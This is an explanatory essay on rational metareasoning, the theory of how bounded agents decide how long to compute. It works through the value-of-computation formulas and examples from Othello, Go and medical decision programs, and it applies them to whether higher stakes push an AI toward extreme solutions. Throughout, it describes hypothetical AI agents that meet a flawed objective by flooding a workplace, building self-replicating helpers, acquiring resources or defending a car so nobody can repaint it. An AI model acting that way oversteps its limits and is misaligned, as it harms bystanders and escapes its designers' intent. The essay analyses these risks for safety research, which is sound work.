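# Rational metareasoning: how bounded agents decide how far to search

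## Bounded agents, flawed objectives and extreme solutions

Rational metareasoning is a theory of how an agent should decide how long to think before it acts. A chess program that works through one more line of play uses up time on its clock, and a firm that commissions another market study may lose the market while it waits. The theory concerns bounded agents, whose limited time, memory or computing power restricts how well they can choose. People, companies and computer programs are all bounded agents. A computation is one step of thinking, such as simulating the result of an action. A bounded agent should keep computing as long as the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the time and other resources the computation uses. This seems to imply that an agent should think longer when more is at stake.

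This matters for AI safety because designers rarely manage to write down exactly what they want from a machine, and a machine that pursued a faulty instruction as thoroughly as possible might do great harm. Some people are reassured that no real machine can be perfectly thorough. Whether they should be depends on what makes a bounded agent search further.

### The cauldron

*Edge instantiation*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a standard illustration based on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron with water. Four buckets would be enough, but the agent floods the whole workplace.

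In the simplest version, the designer has given the agent a score that rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than four. The designer might respond by forbidding the agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent then stays within the limit but builds other agents, which build more agents that flood the room. A more careful designer changes the score to 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns nothing. But the agent cannot be certain that the cauldron will stay full, since equipment may fail or somebody may take water out. Pouring in four buckets and shutting down gives, say, a 99.9% chance of success, while building copies of itself that repeatedly refill the cauldron gives 99.99%. An agent that maximizes its expected score picks the second plan, which also floods the room.

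The scoring rule is the agent's objective, which may differ from what its designers want. Economists and AI researchers usually write an objective as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a plan is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. A candidate is a plan that the agent has thought of and could choose. Search means coming up with candidates and working out how well they score. The flood is an extreme solution, meaning that it scores very highly on the objective and is far from anything the designers had in mind.

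### Why high scores and strange plans may go together

Edge instantiation is the hypothesis that the cauldron example is typical and that, for most objectives people can write down, the highest-scoring option is an extreme solution. Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher. Arbital gives an example from an exchange between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AI systems the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful system would fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiley faces. The ambiguity of the word "smile" is only part of the problem. A system choosing at random among things that count as smiles might well have chosen an ordinary one. But more faces fit in the same space if each is smaller, so a system that maximizes their number makes them as small as possible.

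The hypothesis rests on two premises. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that intelligence does not by itself bring good goals, so a capable agent may understand what its designers meant and still pursue what they wrote. The second, complexity of value, holds that what people want is too complicated for a short formal description. If it were simple, designers could write it down in full, and the highest-scoring plan would be the one they wanted, even if it looked odd.

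The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the mechanism more generally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this claim in a mathematical model. A person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. The attributes compete for resources, so at the limit of what is feasible, more of one means less of another. If the robot settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the robot could score higher by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using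 the freed resources for something the objective rewards, so it would not have settled on that state.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the designer does best with 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximizing only revenue and engagement instead gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

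The theorem does not specify how bad the minimum is, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome may not even be suboptimal. To show that losses can be unlimited, they also require that the omitted attribute can fall far enough and that the feasible states the person would find acceptable stay within finite bounds. They also assume that the robot continues until its objective is as high as possible. In their content example, the designer's total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, so a robot that stopped early could have left the designer better off.

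### The reassurance from limited search

Real agents stop searching before they have evaluated every option. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an entry on alternatives to maximization, acknowledges that an agent with limited computing power cannot work out the expected utility of every possible action. In the 1950s, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described how people instead set a standard, look through options until one meets it, and take that one. If they find nothing for a long time, they may lower the standard. Simon called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

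Soon after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came out, readers raised this point in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading-group discussion. One commenter argued that people satisfice and that an intelligent machine would do the same. Another added that limited matter, energy and time make maximization impossible, and that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimizing. By this reasoning, an agent filling the cauldron would soon think of carrying four buckets, and if it stopped at that plan because it works well enough, it would never reach the idea of self-replicating water carriers.

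Some invented numbers show how much protection this could give. Suppose that an agent has a million possible plans, and that 1,000 of them give at least a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron. Ten of those are floods, and they are the only plans that reach 99.99%. An agent that examines plans in random order and accepts the first one at 99.9% will look at about 1,000 plans on average and choose a flood one time in a hundred. An agent that insists on 99.99% will look at about 91,000 plans on average and choose a flood every time. A real agent would not search at random, and one that started with what people usually do would be safer than the agent that accepts 99.9%, but its safety would still depend on a modest standard and a short search.

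### Limited computation and limited utility

This reassurance differs from the one offered by a limited utility function, though the two are easy to confuse. The careful designer's score of 0 or 1 limits how much the agent can gain, while limited computation restricts how many plans it can examine. An agent can have either limit without the other. With unlimited computing power and a score of 0 or 1, it finds the flood and prefers it. If its score rewards every extra bucket but it can't think of any plan except carrying buckets by hand, it makes only a modest mess.

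A limited utility function gives weak protection on its own, because the agent can keep trying to become more certain that it has met its goal. The philosopher John Danaher describes Bostrom's example of this in a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. An AI told to make a million paperclips will never assign exactly zero probability to having miscounted, so it has a reason to go on making them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a similar example in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their superintelligence wants only to paint one car red, but it finds ways to spend more energy making sure of the color and builds defenses so that nobody can repaint the car.

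These stories depend on what else the agent could do with its effort. The forum post *A Little Puzzle about Termination* quotes an earlier passage by Bostrom about an agent that repeatedly tests whether it has reached its goal. Bostrom grants that the benefit of testing falls steeply with each further test. The agent continues only while no other action has a higher expected utility, so it stops once the effort of another test outweighs the expected benefit.

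A designer could also place the limit in the decision rule, so that the agent accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. This is closer to what Simon had in mind, and it lets the agent carry four buckets and stop, but it does not rule out the flood. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also clears the threshold. Danaher reports a similar reply from Bostrom, that nothing guarantees the AI will reach 95% in a way people would find natural. Danaher was unsure how seriously to take such remote-seeming possibilities when the agent is an advanced AI.

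Yudkowsky's answer to the satisficing proposal explains how an agent might choose an extreme plan even though a mild one would pass. An agent's thinking has many stages, and the rule "good enough will do" may govern only the last. If the earlier stage that proposes plans ranks them by any score and passes on only the winner, that winner can be the flood, which the final stage will find acceptable. The score need not have anything to do with water. In Arbital's example, the component that suggests plans tries to minimize its own use of disk space. A programmer could easily create such a stage, since taking the top-ranked item from a list is as easy as taking a random item from near the top.

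A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the work, since that is good enough if it gets the job done. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a very lazy person who sees a chance to create a hard-working servant. They predict that training an AI to be lazy would produce only superficial laziness, which would not survive in a system capable of, for example, curing cancer. They base this prediction on their experience of the problem and report no experiment.

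Other researchers have tried to design agents without this weakness. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 1% of outcomes. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes an ongoing project on agents that meet constraints and have no objective to maximize. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons, and goals that take few resources to fulfil, should give an agent less reason to invest heavily in infrastructure.

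Yudkowsky's reply refutes the claim that satisficing guarantees mild behavior. It does less to weaken the reassurance that limited search offers, as long as the search stays narrow. A stage that maximizes can choose only among the candidates it has, and the best of five ordinary plans is still an ordinary plan. Likewise, the agent can build a maximizer only if it thinks of that plan.

### The counter-argument from high stakes

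The theory of metareasoning suggests a reason the search might not stay narrow. The argument depends on the stakes, meaning the size of the payoff differences between options.

1. Higher stakes make thinking more valuable. When the options differ by pennies, a better choice gains the agent pennies, and another minute of thought is hardly worth having. When they differ by millions, the same minute may pay for itself many times over.
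2. More thinking widens the search. The agent uses the extra computations to come up with candidates that it would otherwise have missed.
3. A wider search reaches extreme solutions. If edge instantiation is true, the plans with the very highest scores are extreme, and an agent that examines more plans gets closer to the top. Arbital describes this change under the name of the context change problem: an agent that becomes able to search more widely may go from normal-looking solutions to extreme ones. Its objective can stay the same throughout.
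4. The stakes that drive the agent are the stakes that matter for human safety. The agent thinks hardest when its own objective has most to gain or lose, and those are also the occasions on which an extreme solution would do people the most harm.

If all four steps hold, limited search protects well in trivial tasks but poorly in grave ones. An agent that fills cauldrons for a garden party would stop at four buckets. If the same agent were filling a tank that cools a reactor, it would have reason to behave like the one that insists on 99.99%. Its designers could then infer little about how it would behave in a grave task from years of safe behavior in trivial ones.

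Two other factors would strengthen the effect. First, a bounded agent may see the limits on its thinking as something it can change. If more processors or more time would improve an important decision, it is useful to get them first, and Bostrom's agent that keeps testing whether it has succeeded also keeps acquiring resources to run more tests. Second, computing power gets cheaper without any action by the agent, so a search that was too expensive when designers tested a system may be affordable a few years later. In the example of the million plans, the search that ends in a flood is about 91 times as long as the search that usually ends in four buckets. Once the cost of examining a plan falls by that factor, the long search costs no more than the short one did before.

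## How the value of a computation is worked out

The argument from high stakes rests on the premise that thinking is worth more when more is at stake. Checking that premise requires a way to measure how much a piece of thinking is worth. Decision theorists found a way by comparing thinking to gathering information.

### From information to computation

In 1966 Ronald Howard worked out how much a decision-maker should pay for a piece of information. An oil company deciding whether to drill, for example, might pay for a geological survey. The survey is worth as much as the company expects to gain from making a better decision. If the company would drill regardless of the survey's result, it should pay nothing.

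According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson extended this idea to analysis and computation in 1968, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess. Good also introduced the term "Type II rationality" for behavior that takes into account the resources used in thinking. Type I rationality means following the rules of decision theory regardless of those resources. *Selecting Computations* dates Good's term after 1968, but *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) traces it to a paper Good published in 1952.

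Eric Horvitz brought the idea into medical computing. His 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* splits the value of running a program into the benefit of knowing more about the patient and the drawbacks of the computation itself, such as delay. A 1989 paper gives an example. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is only in mild distress, using a ventilator needlessly may mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of pneumonia. If her breathing is failing and nobody treats her, her heart may stop. With more time, the program can estimate the probability of respiratory failure more precisely, but treatment does less good the later it comes. The program should go on calculating only while the expected improvement in its advice outweighs the harm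 from waiting.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, whose *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) became a standard reference for the theory, applied the same reasoning to games. Their program for the board game Othello repeatedly carried out the computation with the highest expected net value until no computation had a positive value, then made the move that looked best. Its opponent evaluated positions in the same way but used alpha-beta search, a standard method that explores lines of play to a fixed depth and skips those that cannot affect the result. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) reports that their program won soundly while examining significantly fewer positions.

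Russell reported results for an improved version in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*. Against alpha-beta search six moves deep, the program won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Against a search two moves deep, each side won eight games, and Russell's program examined about a fifth as many positions. These results are preliminary and come from only a few games. The position counts also leave out the time spent deciding which positions to examine.

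### The metalevel decision problem

Hay and colleagues distinguish the object-level decision about what to do in the world from the metalevel decision about which computations to carry out before acting. They describe the metalevel decision as a problem with the following parts.

The agent has a list of options whose worth it does not know. Its state consists of the results of all its computations so far, which determine its beliefs about each option and so its estimate of each option's expected payoff. It can then either carry out another computation, which changes its beliefs, or stop and take the option with the highest estimate. Its expected total is the estimate for the option it takes, minus an amount c for each computation it carried out. An optimal policy maximizes this total on average.

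The model is simplified in two ways. Every computation carries the same penalty, and all the options are listed from the start, so a computation can improve the estimate for an option but can't add a new one.

*Principles of Metareasoning* defined the value of a computation within a problem of this kind. It is the expected improvement in the decision if the agent carries out that computation and then continues in the best possible way, minus the cost of all the computations involved. If the agent stops straight after the computation, the formula is simple:

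value of computation = expected highest estimate afterwards − highest estimate now − c

The agent does not know the result in advance, so the first term is an average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

When the number of computations is limited and each has only a few possible results, a programmer can find the optimal policy by working backwards. At the last step the agent has to stop, so its expected payoff is its highest estimate. At the step before, the programmer compares stopping with each computation the agent could still carry out, then repeats the comparison for each earlier step. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) uses this procedure to describe ideal behavior, without assuming that the equations can be solved efficiently.

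### A worked example

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe option, which gives a reward of 1/2, and an untried one, which gives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent has no idea how likely success is, so it treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Its estimate for the untried option is therefore also 1/2.

The agent can simulate the untried option once, and the simulation succeeds with the same unknown probability as the option itself. The agent's estimate of that probability rises to 2/3 after a success and falls to 1/3 after a failure. With this starting belief, the estimate is always the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of simulations plus two. If the simulation succeeds, the agent takes the untried option and expects 2/3. If it fails, the agent takes the safe option and gets 1/2. Both results are equally likely, so the agent expects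 7/12 on average, compared with 1/2 without the simulation. The gain is 1/12, so the simulation is worth running if c is less than 1/12.

The simulation helps only because the agent can switch options. The average of 2/3 and 1/3 is 1/2, so on average the simulation does not raise the estimated value of the untried option. An agent that had to take that option whatever the result would still expect 1/2 from it, and simulating would only reduce its net return by c.

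A computation has no value if it cannot change the agent's choice. The agent's possible new estimates for an option must average to its present estimate, because otherwise it should have changed that estimate already. So if the same option looks best after every possible result, the agent expects the same payoff with or without the computation. Suppose the safe option pays 0.7, and one success would raise the estimate for the untried option only to 2/3. The agent will take the safe option either way, so a single simulation has no value, however much it might teach the agent. Russell's Othello program saved effort by ignoring any position that could not change which move looked best.

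If the agent could learn the untried option's true probability of success, it would take that option whenever the probability was above 1/2. This would happen half the time, with an average payoff of 3/4. The rest of the time, the agent would take the safe option, which pays 1/2. Its expected payoff would be 5/8, so the value of perfect information is 1/8. That is the most any number of simulations can be worth, and the first simulation provides two thirds of it.

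### Looking one step ahead

To calculate the full value of a computation, the agent would have to consider every way its thinking might continue. Russell and Wefald avoided this by valuing each computation as if it were the last one before acting. Hay and colleagues call the resulting rule the myopic policy. An agent following it applies the simple formula above and stops when no single computation is worth doing.

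Such an agent often stops too early. Suppose that the safe option again has a payoff of 1/2 and that the first simulation succeeded, so the estimate for the untried option is 2/3. A second success would raise the estimate to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, level with the safe option. The agent would gain nothing by switching in either case, so the second simulation has no value on its own. The myopic agent therefore stops here, even if the computational cost of a simulation is tiny. Multiplying all the payoffs by a million would not change this, because the simulation's value would still be zero.

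An agent that looked further ahead would see a reason to run a second simulation and, only if that one failed, a third. The chance of needing the third is 1/3. At that point the two options would be level, and the third simulation would move the estimate to 3/5 or 2/5 with equal probability, for an expected gain of 1/20. On average, the plan gains 1/60 and takes 4/3 simulations, so it is worthwhile whenever c is below 1/80. The same calculation applies if the first simulation fails. The myopic agent never runs a second simulation here and never expects more than 7/12, while an agent that looks further ahead could come close to 5/8 if c were very small.

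Russell and Wefald knew of this weakness and called their single-step assumption "untenable in general" in the same paper that reported their success at Othello. Hay and colleagues measured its effects in a similar problem with 25 untried options. As they lowered the penalty for each simulation, the myopic policy's results soon leveled off, because it quickly reached a position where no single simulation could change its choice. Their "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations but only about one option at a time, did much better.

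The myopic policy may stop computing too soon, but it never continues when it should stop. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic policy carries out a computation, the optimal policy also carries one out, though perhaps a different one. If computing once and then stopping is better than stopping now, then stopping now cannot be optimal. They also proved that when the myopic policy stops, the optimal policy is sure to stop too if the myopic policy would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to. The example doesn't meet this condition when a simulation costs less than 1/20, because the myopic agent stops after one success but would run another simulation if it had one success and one failure.

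### Choosing what to think about

An agent that has decided to keep thinking must also decide which option to examine. This choice resembles the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. Many game-playing programs use the UCT method, which uses an algorithm designed for bandit problems to choose the next line of play to simulate.

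Hay and colleagues argue that choosing what to simulate is different from a bandit problem. A gambler loses money by playing a bad machine, but an agent that simulates a bad option loses only the time the simulation takes, which is usually the same as for a good one. Because bandit algorithms are designed to limit the gambler's losses, they tend to avoid options that currently look poor, even when more simulation might show that one of them is the best. They also have no rule for stopping, because they are meant for a gambler who keeps playing indefinitely. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, adds that UCT is designed to collect high rewards inside its simulations, although only the real move matters.

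Hay and colleagues tested their approach by modifying Pachi, a strong Go program. Their version used estimates of the value of information to choose which immediate move to simulate, stopped early when further simulation seemed worth too little, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. It won up to 64% of games on a small board against Pachi's standard UCT engine.

In the cauldron example, an agent that had to try out its plans for real would have good reason to avoid strange ones. But simulating a flood need not take more computation than simulating four trips with a bucket, so an agent that chooses its computations by their value will simulate the flood if that plan is on the list and has a good enough chance of scoring highest.

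Which option the agent should study also depends on what it can fall back on. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a risky option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and a steady one is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. The third option is a fallback whose value the agent already knows. The agent can find out the exact value of the risky or the steady option, but each time it does so, 0.2 is subtracted from its total. The table gives the agent's expected total for two values of the fallback, assuming it makes the best choices after its first step.

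| Worth of the fallback | Stop at once | Study the risky option first | Study the steady option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

When the fallback is worth 0, the agent would take the steady option if it studied nothing. If it studied that option first and found it was worth only 0.25, it would have no good alternative unless it went on to study the risky one. It does better to study the risky option first and keep the steady one in reserve. When the fallback is worth 1, learning that the steady option is worth little does little harm, because the agent can take the fallback instead. The steady option also has the higher possible payoff, so in this case the agent should study it first.

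The order reverses even though the two uncertain options have not changed. An agent therefore cannot always choose optimally by scoring each option on its own and studying the one with the highest score, as a gambler can in standard bandit problems. If the fallback is worth 1.75 or more, neither option can beat it, and the agent should study neither. How far an agent should search for unusual plans depends partly on how good its ordinary plan already is.

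### The cost of deciding how to think

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) argues most forcefully that this leads to an infinite regress. Suppose an agent tries to maximize the payoff of its plan minus a penalty for the effort of evaluating that plan. Maximizing this difference also takes effort, and to account for that effort the agent would need a third level of reasoning, then a fourth, and so on without end. Each level is typically harder than the one below it. Ortega and colleagues conclude that no agent can fully account for the limits on its own thinking.

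In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover with a sandstorm approaching. The longer the rover plans, the better its plan becomes, but the closer the storm gets. They proved that finding the best balance between planning and acting is at most polynomially harder than planning with no regard for time, so the extra work does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It is still appreciably more work than the planning itself, and the procedure in their proof may require the rover to finish its plan before it can tell whether planning was worthwhile.

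The objection rules out perfect metareasoning for most real agents, but they can still benefit from doing some. Sezener compares the choice with training a neural network. Random changes to the network take almost no computation to choose but rarely help, while calculating the best possible change at each step is too slow. A quick, rough calculation of how to change the network often works best in practice, because it leaves time for many more steps. Lin and colleagues took this approach themselves. Their planner quickly estimates how much the current round of computation will improve the plan, on the assumption that this round will be the last, and repeats the estimate at every step. It performed well in their simulated tests, especially where good metareasoning could help a lot.

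The agent can also use rules worked out beforehand. Horvitz called for such "compiled" strategies in 1987. In the example with the safe and the untried option, a programmer could calculate the optimal choice for every combination of successes and failures and store the answers in a table, so the agent would only have to look up whether to go on. The regress ends there because the agent does not deliberate about whether to consult the table. However, the table will be of little help in situations the programmer did not foresee.

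The agent can also learn a rule from experience. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) presents a method called Bayesian metalevel policy search. The benefit of a computation normally lies between the benefit if the agent stops right afterwards and the value of perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate. The method therefore estimates the benefit as a weighted average of these two and a third quantity, the value of perfect information about only the unknowns that the computation concerns. It then subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost, because one computation often leads to others. To find good weights, the program tries different settings on many practice problems and keeps those that give the best results after costs.

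On problems like the one with the untried option, but with two to five untried options and no safe one, the learned policy achieved 99.1% of the optimal score. That score averaged 0.660, compared with 0.60 for the myopic policy and 0.20 for an agent that always thought for as long as it could. Hay and colleagues' blinkered policy did very slightly better than the learned one. In a simpler problem about when to stop, Callaway and colleagues tested which quantities best predicted the exact value of a computation. When the penalty for computing was high, the myopic quantity was enough. When the penalty was low, the value of perfect information mattered more, which fits the myopic policy's tendency to stop too soon.

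Callaway and colleagues then took the time spent on metareasoning into account in a test about an approaching tornado. An emergency manager has 24 hours and one supercomputer to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20. At first the manager puts the risk to each city at 10%, so leaving people where they are has an expected cost of 2, and evacuation is better. One reassuring simulation lowers the risk to 5% and the expected cost to 1, the same as evacuating. A second lowers the expected cost to about 0.67. A myopic manager would therefore see no value in the first simulation. The learned policy chose each simulation in a few milliseconds, while a simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even when the researchers counted 3.6 seconds for each choice, the policy led to better decisions than dividing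 the simulations evenly among the cities. They did not count the time spent on training, which a user would do once, in advance.

Recent AI systems also gain from learned or explicit metareasoning. *When to Plan* (2026) describes a navigation program that learned when to plan and when to react. It reached its goals faster than every rule that used a fixed amount of computation, and it planned less when planning took longer. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave language-model agents an explicit step for deciding what work was worth doing. This step improved results in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, across three leading models and four benchmarks. In long runs, however, the decision "becomes work in its own right", according to the paper.

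These replies preserve the theory as a standard for judging rules that need little computation, but they weaken any prediction about how a particular agent will behave. An agent that follows such a rule will think longer about a high-stakes decision only if the rule takes the stakes into account. Callaway and colleagues' method does so because it calculates its quantities from the payoffs, whereas a rule such as "run 50 simulations per move" does not. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes an intermediate case, a system that predicts the results of possible actions. The paper defines the value of further computation by its effect on the task, but the component that decides when to stop learns from how much each extra step reduces the prediction error. If two predictions are equally hard, this training does not appear to make the component spend longer on the one that matters more.

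## When higher stakes justify more computation, and when they do not

A short proof shows that if every payoff in a decision grows in the same proportion and the cost of a computation stays the same, a rational agent should, on average, think at least as long. In real emergencies, one of those conditions often fails, and a rational agent may then think for the same amount of time or less.

### Larger payoffs and cheaper computations

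Suppose we multiply every payoff in a decision by S, while each computation still subtracts c from the agent's total. Let V be the expected payoff, in the original units, of the option the agent finally takes, and let N be the expected number of computations. The agent's expected total is then SV − cN. Dividing by S gives V − (c/S)N, and the same policy maximizes both expressions. The agent should therefore behave exactly as if the payoffs had stayed the same and c had been divided by S.

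In the earlier choice between a safe option that yields 1/2 and an untried one that yields 1 or nothing, the first simulation is worth 1/12, or about 0.083. If each simulation subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward, the agent should not run any. If the safe option yields 5 and the untried one yields 10 or nothing, and each simulation still subtracts 0.1, the agent should act as if it faced the original choice with only 0.01 subtracted per simulation. It runs the first simulation and, since 0.01 is below 1/80, goes on to a second.

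The general result is that the expected number of computations under the best policy cannot fall as the stakes rise. To prove it, compare two costs, with c₁ higher than c₂. Let the best policy at c₁ have an expected payoff of V₁ and an expected number of computations of N₁, and let V₂ and N₂ be the same quantities for the best policy at c₂. Each policy does at least as well as the other at its own cost:

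V₁ − c₁N₁ ≥ V₂ − c₁N₂

V₂ − c₂N₂ ≥ V₁ − c₂N₁

Adding the two lines removes V₁ and V₂ and leaves (c₁ − c₂)(N₂ − N₁) ≥ 0. Since c₁ is higher than c₂, N₂ must be at least as large as N₁. Higher stakes have the same effect as a lower cost, so they cannot reduce the expected number either.

The proof makes no assumption about what the options are or what the computations reveal. But it applies only to the expected number of computations under the best policy. On a particular occasion, an agent with more at stake may choose a different computation that happens to settle the decision sooner. The expected number may also stay flat over a wide range of stakes before it rises.

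### How much more computation

Hay and colleagues proved two limits on how much the best policy computes. The first is that the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. Thinking can't gain the agent more than perfect information would, so an agent that expected to lose more than that by thinking would do better to act at once. In the example, perfect information is worth 1/8, so if c is 0.001 per simulation, the agent should expect to run at most 125 simulations.

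The second limit applies to problems like this one, with one known option and one uncertain option, and it holds for every run. After n simulations, one more result can shift the agent's estimate only slightly, and the expected gain from it is at most 1/(4(n + 3)), which is 1/12 for the first simulation. Once this bound falls to c, the cost of a simulation, no later simulation can be worth running, so the agent never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3. At a cost of 0.001 the maximum is 247 simulations, and with ten times the stakes it is 2,497.

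Both numbers are upper limits, and the agent may stop far below them. Finding the best policy also takes longer as the limit rises. The time grows with the square of 1/c, so raising the stakes tenfold can multiply it by a hundred. Hay and colleagues think finding the best policy is worth the time when computations use a lot of resources or the decision is critical.

In other problems, the actual number of computations has no upper limit. Hay and colleagues give the example of a known option that succeeds half the time and an untried option whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. Each simulated success doubles the odds that the untried option's rate is two thirds, and each failure halves them. If the penalty for each simulation is small, the agent continues until either successes or failures lead by some margin. Successes and failures can keep canceling out, so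 a run can exceed any given length, though very long runs are very unlikely.

In this example, the average number of simulations grows slowly as the stakes rise. At a cost of 0.001, the best margin is five and the agent runs about 14 simulations on average. Multiplying the stakes by ten raises the average to about 27, and multiplying them by a hundred raises it to about 36, which is less than three times the original number. Each extra step in the margin roughly halves the remaining chance of a mistake, so a few more simulations are enough to offset a large increase in the stakes.

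### The price of finding the flood

The same reasoning applies to the plan that causes the flood in Arbital's cauldron example. Carrying four buckets gives a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron, and the self-replicating water carriers give 99.99%. Let a full cauldron be worth S units of computation to the agent and an empty one nothing. The second plan is then worth 0.0009S more than the first. If finding it takes 1 unit of computation and the search is sure to succeed, searching is worthwhile only when 0.0009S is greater than 1, so S must exceed about 1,111.

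At stakes of 1,000 or less, the agent can rule out the search without knowing anything about what it might find. Even a plan certain to work would improve on four buckets by only 0.001S, which is at most 1. Between 1,000 and 1,111, a search could be worthwhile only if it found something better than the flood. Above 1,111, the flood is worth looking for. Someone who watched this agent at stakes of 500 and then 1,000 would see no change in its behavior to warn them about the flood.

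The agent also has to carry out the plan it finds. Suppose building and running the water carriers costs 9 units more than carrying four buckets. The search is now worthwhile only if 0.0009S exceeds 10, so the threshold rises to about 11,111. If the extra cost were 99 units instead of 9, the threshold would be about 111,111. These figures include only costs that the agent's objective counts, so a plan that uses somebody else's pumps may cost the agent very little if the objective ignores that use.

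If carrying out the plan uses up more value as the stakes rise, the threshold may disappear. For example, if it uses up a thousandth of a full cauldron's value, or 0.001S, and gains only 0.0009S, the agent should reject the plan at any stakes.

The assumption that the search will succeed is also generous. If its chance of success were one in a hundred, S would have to exceed about 111,000, ignoring the cost of carrying out the plan. In the earlier example, ten of the million possible plans are floods, so a randomly drawn plan has a one in 100,000 chance of being a flood. An agent that has already found an ordinary plan should examine another only if S is more than about 111 million times the cost of examining it. This threshold may not be prohibitive, because a computer may examine a plan for a tiny fraction of a cent.

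### Large sums that make no difference

Only the differences between options matter in these calculations. Adding a million to every payoff raises the highest estimate by a million both before and after a computation, so the gap between the two, which is the computation's value, stays the same. If a billion-dollar merger will go ahead either way, a company choosing a caterer for the signing has only the quality of the lunch at stake. The importance of the occasion gives a rational agent no reason to think harder about the choice.

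High stakes also make no difference when one option is certain to be best, because further computation then has zero value and multiplying by S leaves it at zero.

This exception does not cover an option that is only very likely to be best. Hay and colleagues' second limit has a more general form for a known option with any reward between 0 and 1. At a cost of 0.001 per simulation, the agent runs at most 6 simulations if the known reward is 0.99, compared with 247 if it is 1/2. With ten times the stakes, the limit of 6 rises to 96. Large enough stakes can justify simulation as long as there is some chance of finding a better option. If the known reward is 1, no option can be better, so the agent never runs a simulation.

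Whether a computation can change the choice depends on what the agent believes. An agent convinced that no plan can beat four buckets will not look for a better one, even if it exists and a great deal depends on the cauldron.

### When delay becomes more costly

The scaling result assumes that c stays fixed while the payoffs grow. This is reasonable if c is the price of electricity or an analyst's wages, but less so if it mainly reflects delay, because the emergency that raises the payoffs can also make each second of delay more harmful. Suppose the delay from each computation destroys a fixed share d of the payoffs. Then c equals dS, and dividing by S leaves d, so the stakes cancel out and the agent should think for as long as it would in a trivial case. If d is larger in grave cases, the agent should think for less time.

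One example is Protos, a medical decision program that Eric Horvitz and others built at Stanford. Its belief network stores the probabilities that connect diseases with symptoms and test results. Working out the exact probability of a disease takes many steps, so Protos calculates an upper and a lower bound and narrows the gap between them. It also has a threshold probability above which treating the disease is better than the alternative. Before each step, it estimates whether narrowing the gap further is worth the delay.

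In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) described a way to quantify the harm of delayed treatment in an emergency. A decision-maker imagines a treatment that either cures the condition at once or kills instantly and painlessly, then judges what risk of death would make this gamble as attractive as ordinary treatment at a given time. The acceptable risk rises as ordinary treatment comes later, and the increase is the measure of that harm, expressed in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death). Rutledge, an emergency physician, supplied the judgments.

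In one test, Horvitz and Rutledge gave Protos a ventilator decision like the earlier one about the woman in intensive care. It reasoned for 20 seconds and advised against ventilation. When they reduced the harm from each second of delay, to represent a less critical patient, Protos reasoned for 40 seconds and gave the same advice.

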